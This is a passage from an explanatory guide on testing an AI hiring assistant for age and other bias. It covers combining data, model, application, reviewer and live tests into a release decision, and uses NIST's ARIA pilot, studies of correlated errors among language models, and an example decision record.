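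After reweighting or retraining, a model needs a full retest, including for groups whose earlier results were satisfactory. Buying a different product takes longer, and the operator still has to choose its settings. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested that software and examined group differences in false matches at lower thresholds and in correct matches at higher ones, so an operator could still choose a bad setting.

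None of these repairs helps the people already affected. If the fault began with a model update in March, the company can use its logs to find the applicants whose scores the update lowered, have recruiters reassess them without the scores, and invite the strong candidates to apply for the next vacancy. The original jobs are gone, and some applicants will have found other work. Reassessing 300 applications at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Without logs, the company would have to reread every application since March, which would take much longer.

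One employer can do only a little for applicants whom a shared tool rejects everywhere, but it can offer them a second route that doesn't use the vendor's score, such as a short practical test. If there are too many rejected applicants to test, the employer can offer the route to a random share of them. The employer would also learn from the results how many good applicants the tool has been turning away.

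## Combining the tests into one decision to release, repair or stop

The logistics company has to decide whether to release the assistant, repair it or drop it, using results from several kinds of test that may conflict. For example, the training data may look sound even though the finished application gives older applicants lower scores, or the application may pass its tests but recruiters may overrule it unfairly.

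### What each kind of test can detect

| Test | Can detect | Misses | Who can run it | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Missing groups, biased labels, proxies, filters that remove a dialect | Anything that training, the application or its users add | Whoever holds the data: the developer for web text, the vendor or customer for fine-tuning examples | Before each retraining, and when a source or form changes |
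| Model | Score gaps between paired CVs, effects of order, changes after compression | Effects of the system prompt, documents and filters | The developer, the vendor, or anyone who can reach the same model directly | With each new model, version or level of compression |
| Application | Gaps in scores and summaries that come from the prompt, memory, retrieval or filters | Differences between real applicants that invented CVs leave out, and what recruiters do with the scores | The vendor, or a customer or outside tester with a test account | When any component changes, and for each new type of job |
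| Reviewer | Recruiters who copy biased advice or overrule good advice unevenly | Kinds of fault that nobody planted in the test cases | The employer | When reviewers, their instructions or their workload change |
| Live | Gaps in real outcomes, and changes in applicants or use | Rare failures, very small groups, and good applicants whom the company rejected | The employer, with the vendor's logs | Every month or quarter, and after any change that calls for a retest |

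Many faults show up in only one or two rows of the table. For example, only reviewer and live tests can reveal that recruiters habitually overrule good scores for older applicants, so perfect results in the first three rows are no evidence against it. A company that can afford only some of the tests should start with the application and reviewer tests, because they cover the product as people will use it. Data and model tests are more useful for finding causes.

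### From several results to one decision

Averaging the results would be a mistake. If four tests found no age gap and the test of the complete application found a gap of five points, the average gap would be one point. That would meet the company's limit, but older applicants would still lose five points.

Requiring a pass on every test can block an unbiased assistant. With five independent tests at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, such an assistant will fail at least one 23% of the time. The company may then be tempted to rerun the failed test until the assistant passes. If the test has 80% power, a biased assistant has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. After a failure, the company should instead run one larger test, with its size fixed in advance, and keep both results.

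A failure in an early row needn't block release. For example, the model might score older applicants three points lower than younger ones when it receives a plain request, but score both groups evenly when the application supplies agreed criteria. The company can release that product, but it should record the model's gap, because a later change to the criteria could make the gap reappear.

Release makes sense when the complete application and its reviewers meet limits the company set beforehand, and the remaining uncertainty is small enough to monitor in live use. Repair makes sense when the company has traced a gap to a part it can change and the old process can run in the meantime. The company should stop if a serious failure survives the repair, if nobody can find its cause, or if it can't test how the assistant treats a group that the assistant could badly harm.

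### When three kinds of test disagreed

NIST's ARIA programme offers a rare public example of tests that disagreed about the same products. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a user's diet, or plan a trip.

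NIST tested them at three levels. Despite its name, "model testing" meant sending a fixed script of prompts to the finished application. The meal planner's script had eight prompts about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, including requests on behalf of a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and someone with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for their own needs. Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues in all, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

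The table gives NIST's example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST (2025) warns that comparisons between applications are not meaningful, so scores are comparable only within a row. The overall score is the worst score among the three levels. An average would have given the meal planner 4.2 and hidden its poor result on the script.

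*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three possible reasons for the meal planner's gap. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble real use. The detailed scores count against the first reason. Annotators answered the same five questions about both sets of dialogues, and they too saw fewer problems when people planned their own meals, with scores averaging 2.84 for the field test and 6.30 for the script.

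The television application's gap had a different cause. The annotators' average on those five questions rose only from 2.29 to 2.88. Most of the increase came from field testers who found the answers unhelpful and incomplete, although their score for revealed spoilers was 0. The gap also grew because NIST took the median of the testers' scores on five questions (5.00) rather than the mean (3.33). Using the mean would have cut the field score to about 3.5 and the overall score to 3.55.

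Greenberg and colleagues drew on small samples (196 annotated sessions, 19 field testers and 51 red teamers), and they advise against ranking applications because the scores have no uncertainty estimates.

The scores also did not measure bias directly. They measured validity, the degree to which an application's output met the requirements of its intended use. The meal task was only a stand-in for risks such as harmful bias. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) had hoped to explore whether performance varied between population subgroups, but 19 field testers are far too few to compare groups.

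The pilot is still a useful guide to handling disagreement. If the logistics company's scripted test and its recruiters' trial give different answers, the company can remove one difference between them at a time. For example, it could put the recruiters' real requests through the scripted test and have the same assessors grade both sets of outputs. In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of such an evaluation. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

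### Why layers of testing add up to less than they seem

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails, others will still work. Suppose three layers of testing each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of faults. Now suppose that one fault in ten is invisible to every layer, and that each layer misses 20% of the rest. The three layers together then miss

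0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 10.7%

which is 13 times as many. A fourth layer of the same kind would only reduce this to 10.1%, while halving the shared blind spot would reduce it to 5.8%. Engineers know this problem as common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses the protection of particle accelerators, notes that even a small common cause can dominate the failure rate of combined barriers.

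The multiplication is valid only for tests that could each have caught the fault. A data check adds no protection against a biased recruiter.

Even separately built systems rarely fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a study of AI-written code, where a majority vote among five programs from different models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

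Language models share mistakes when they answer questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with one right and three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Some agreement is natural because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, but a second model would need to avoid that answer to catch the first model's mistake. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

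The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from a human rating correlated at about 0.65. That may overstate how much error the models share, because an unusual human rating makes every model deviate in the same direction.

A model judge that makes the same mistake as the system it assesses will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves. Changing the type of judge may not help much, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language-model judges and specialised decision models were correlated. For the same reason, a second assistant is a poor benchmark. In tests by Bone and colleagues, post-training made most of the models biased against older applicants, so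 two assistants could give the same applicant the same unfair score.

Tests can share a weakness even when different people run them. If the company's list of groups omits disability, every test from the training data to the monthly figures will omit it. If one judge checks the application's summaries before release, selects which ones reviewers read and monitors the live product, a biased phrase it misses will get past all three checks. Several tests could use the managers' old ratings as ground truth and miss the same prejudice each time. All the test CVs might be two pages long and in fluent English, which would leave other kinds of CV untested.

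*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protection channels that rely on different measurements and technologies to reduce common-cause failure. AI Verify Foundation describes a similar approach in a test for Changi General Hospital in Singapore, which uses an application to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up. The testing firm Softserve used a language model to judge the final summary. It also used ordinary scripts to compare the extracted facts with an expert's version, and the recommendation with the decision tree in the medical guideline. The scripts can't misread a report as a language model might, but they would repeat any error by the expert.

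The logistics company can plant faults to measure how often two checks miss the same ones. Suppose it mixes 100 biased summaries into the material for a model judge and a human reviewer, and each misses 20. If their misses were independent, both would miss about four of the same summaries. If they miss 15 of the same summaries, the reviewer catches only five of the 20 that got past the judge. Reading those 15 should show what kind of bias both overlook. The method can't reveal kinds of bias that nobody thought to plant.

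### What organisations do in practice

Few organisations test at every stage. The AI Verify Foundation's 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 applications with 16 testing firms. Many of the tests took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks. They usually used a few hundred cases, which could rule out only failure rates above roughly 1%. Participants reported difficulty finding or generating suitable test data for 13 of the 17 applications.

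Only five of the organisations made unfair bias a priority, compared with 15 for inaccuracy. That is reasonable for some products, such as a tool that restructures computer code, but a tool that summarises medical reports could serve some groups worse than others. Although 12 of the applications had a human in the loop, the pilot concentrated on technical tests, so it provides no evidence that those people caught biased outputs. The participants had agreed to let outsiders test their products, so they may have been more careful than most.

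Published audits leave similar gaps. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) searched 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system interact with each other, with their surroundings or with other AI systems, and found 58 that qualified. About two-thirds of those proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, under 5% cited an established standard, and only about a quarter involved an outside vendor. Some audits that claimed to cover a whole system had measured only the model.

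The review's searches ended in November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases, so it leaves out recent work and probably many commercial audits. But its explanation that auditors examine what they can access also fits the pilot. Davis and colleagues mention an earlier audit of the hiring vendor pymetrics, in which the auditors examined one product and left out other tools because they lacked access.

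### Buying without access to the data or the model

A buyer without access can still run three of the five kinds of test. The logistics company needs only a test account to submit paired CVs, and it controls its own reviewers and hiring records. It can also detect some faults inside the application from outside. For example, it can submit two versions of a long CV, one with a forklift licence on page one and the other with the licence on page four. If the second version scores lower, the application may be cutting off long CVs.

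For data and model tests, the company has to ask the vendor for documents. NIST is drafting a standard that lists the fields that public documentation of models and datasets should or could include, and a buyer can use these lists as a checklist. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) suggests that agencies buying AI could require benchmarks and ratings for each stage of development. A rating alone is of little use to a buyer, so the company should also ask how many cases it is based on and which groups they covered.

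Outside evaluations of the underlying model can fill some gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 248 sources that reported evaluations of models after their release. Third parties produced 211 of them on their own and model developers only 17, so a buyer who reads only the developer's website will miss most of this evidence. But these evaluations don't cover the vendor's prompt, documents or filters.

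The company can also have the vendor run tests that need inside access. It sends its own CVs, asks for results with retrieval switched on and off, and requires every output rather than a summary. It shouldn't reveal which CVs form pairs or what result it hopes for. It can roughly check the vendor's figures by running some of the same CVs through an ordinary account. In AI Verify Foundation's pilot, some outside testers could work through a programming interface or with anonymised records of inputs, outputs and intermediate steps. A contract can require the vendor to provide the same access.

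Taking part in ARIA is no substitute for test results. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme, and the pilot's rules barred participants from advertising their involvement or making performance claims. If a vendor will not share documents, allow inside tests or even provide a test account, the company cannot find out how the assistant treats older applicants before using it on real ones, so the company should not use that product for screening.

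### The record behind the decision

The person who approves the release needs a short record that is specific enough for someone else to check. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The table shows what a decision-maker should require, with invented entries for the logistics company.

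| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact product | Assistant and model versions, compression, system prompt, searchable documents, cut-off of 70 |
| Permitted use | Scoring applicants for warehouse manager jobs, but not setting their pay |
| Groups and limits, with the date set | Age, sex, ethnicity, and women over 45 returning to work; average score gap of at most one point; set before the first test |
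| Data | Company's fine-tuning examples checked; web text not checked, because the developer disclosed nothing |
| Model | Compressed version tested alone on the same CVs; older applicants scored 0.5 points lower (95% interval 0.1 to 0.9) |
| Application | 600 pairs of CVs; older applicants scored 0.4 points lower (0.0 to 0.8); no discriminatory remarks about 3,000 different applicants, so a rate below 0.1% |
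| Reviewers | Corrected 30 of 40 planted errors against older applicants and 33 of 40 against younger ones; too few cases to tell whether the rates differ |
| Live | Shadow run with 500 applicants; the assistant recommended older applicants 4 percentage points less often (−6 to 14) |
| Failures and repairs | Old interview notes had widened the age gap; the vendor removed them and retested on new CVs |
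| Shared weaknesses | One model judge screened all the summaries; every invented CV was in English |
| Not tested | Applicants who ask for a disability adjustment |
| Who tested | Vendor: model; outside firm, paid by the company: application; company: all other tests |
| Decision | Limited release for six months, with a second recruiter reading every rejection; name of the director who approved it, and any objections |
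| Conditions for pausing | The limits that trigger a pause, who can order it, and the process that replaces the assistant |

The complete record doesn't support a full release, although the application's results alone would. The shadow run doesn't rule out a 14-point gap, and the reviewer test is too small to show whether recruiters treat the two age groups alike. Since neither result proves a fault, the director chooses a limited release to gather more evidence, with a second reader to protect applicants in the meantime.

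The director should also ask what result would have changed the decision. If nobody can name one, the tests had no influence on it. Entries such as "not checked" and "not tested" must stay in the record, and each needs a consequence. In this case, until the company has tested how the assistant scores applicants who ask for a disability adjustment, recruiters should assess those applicants without it.
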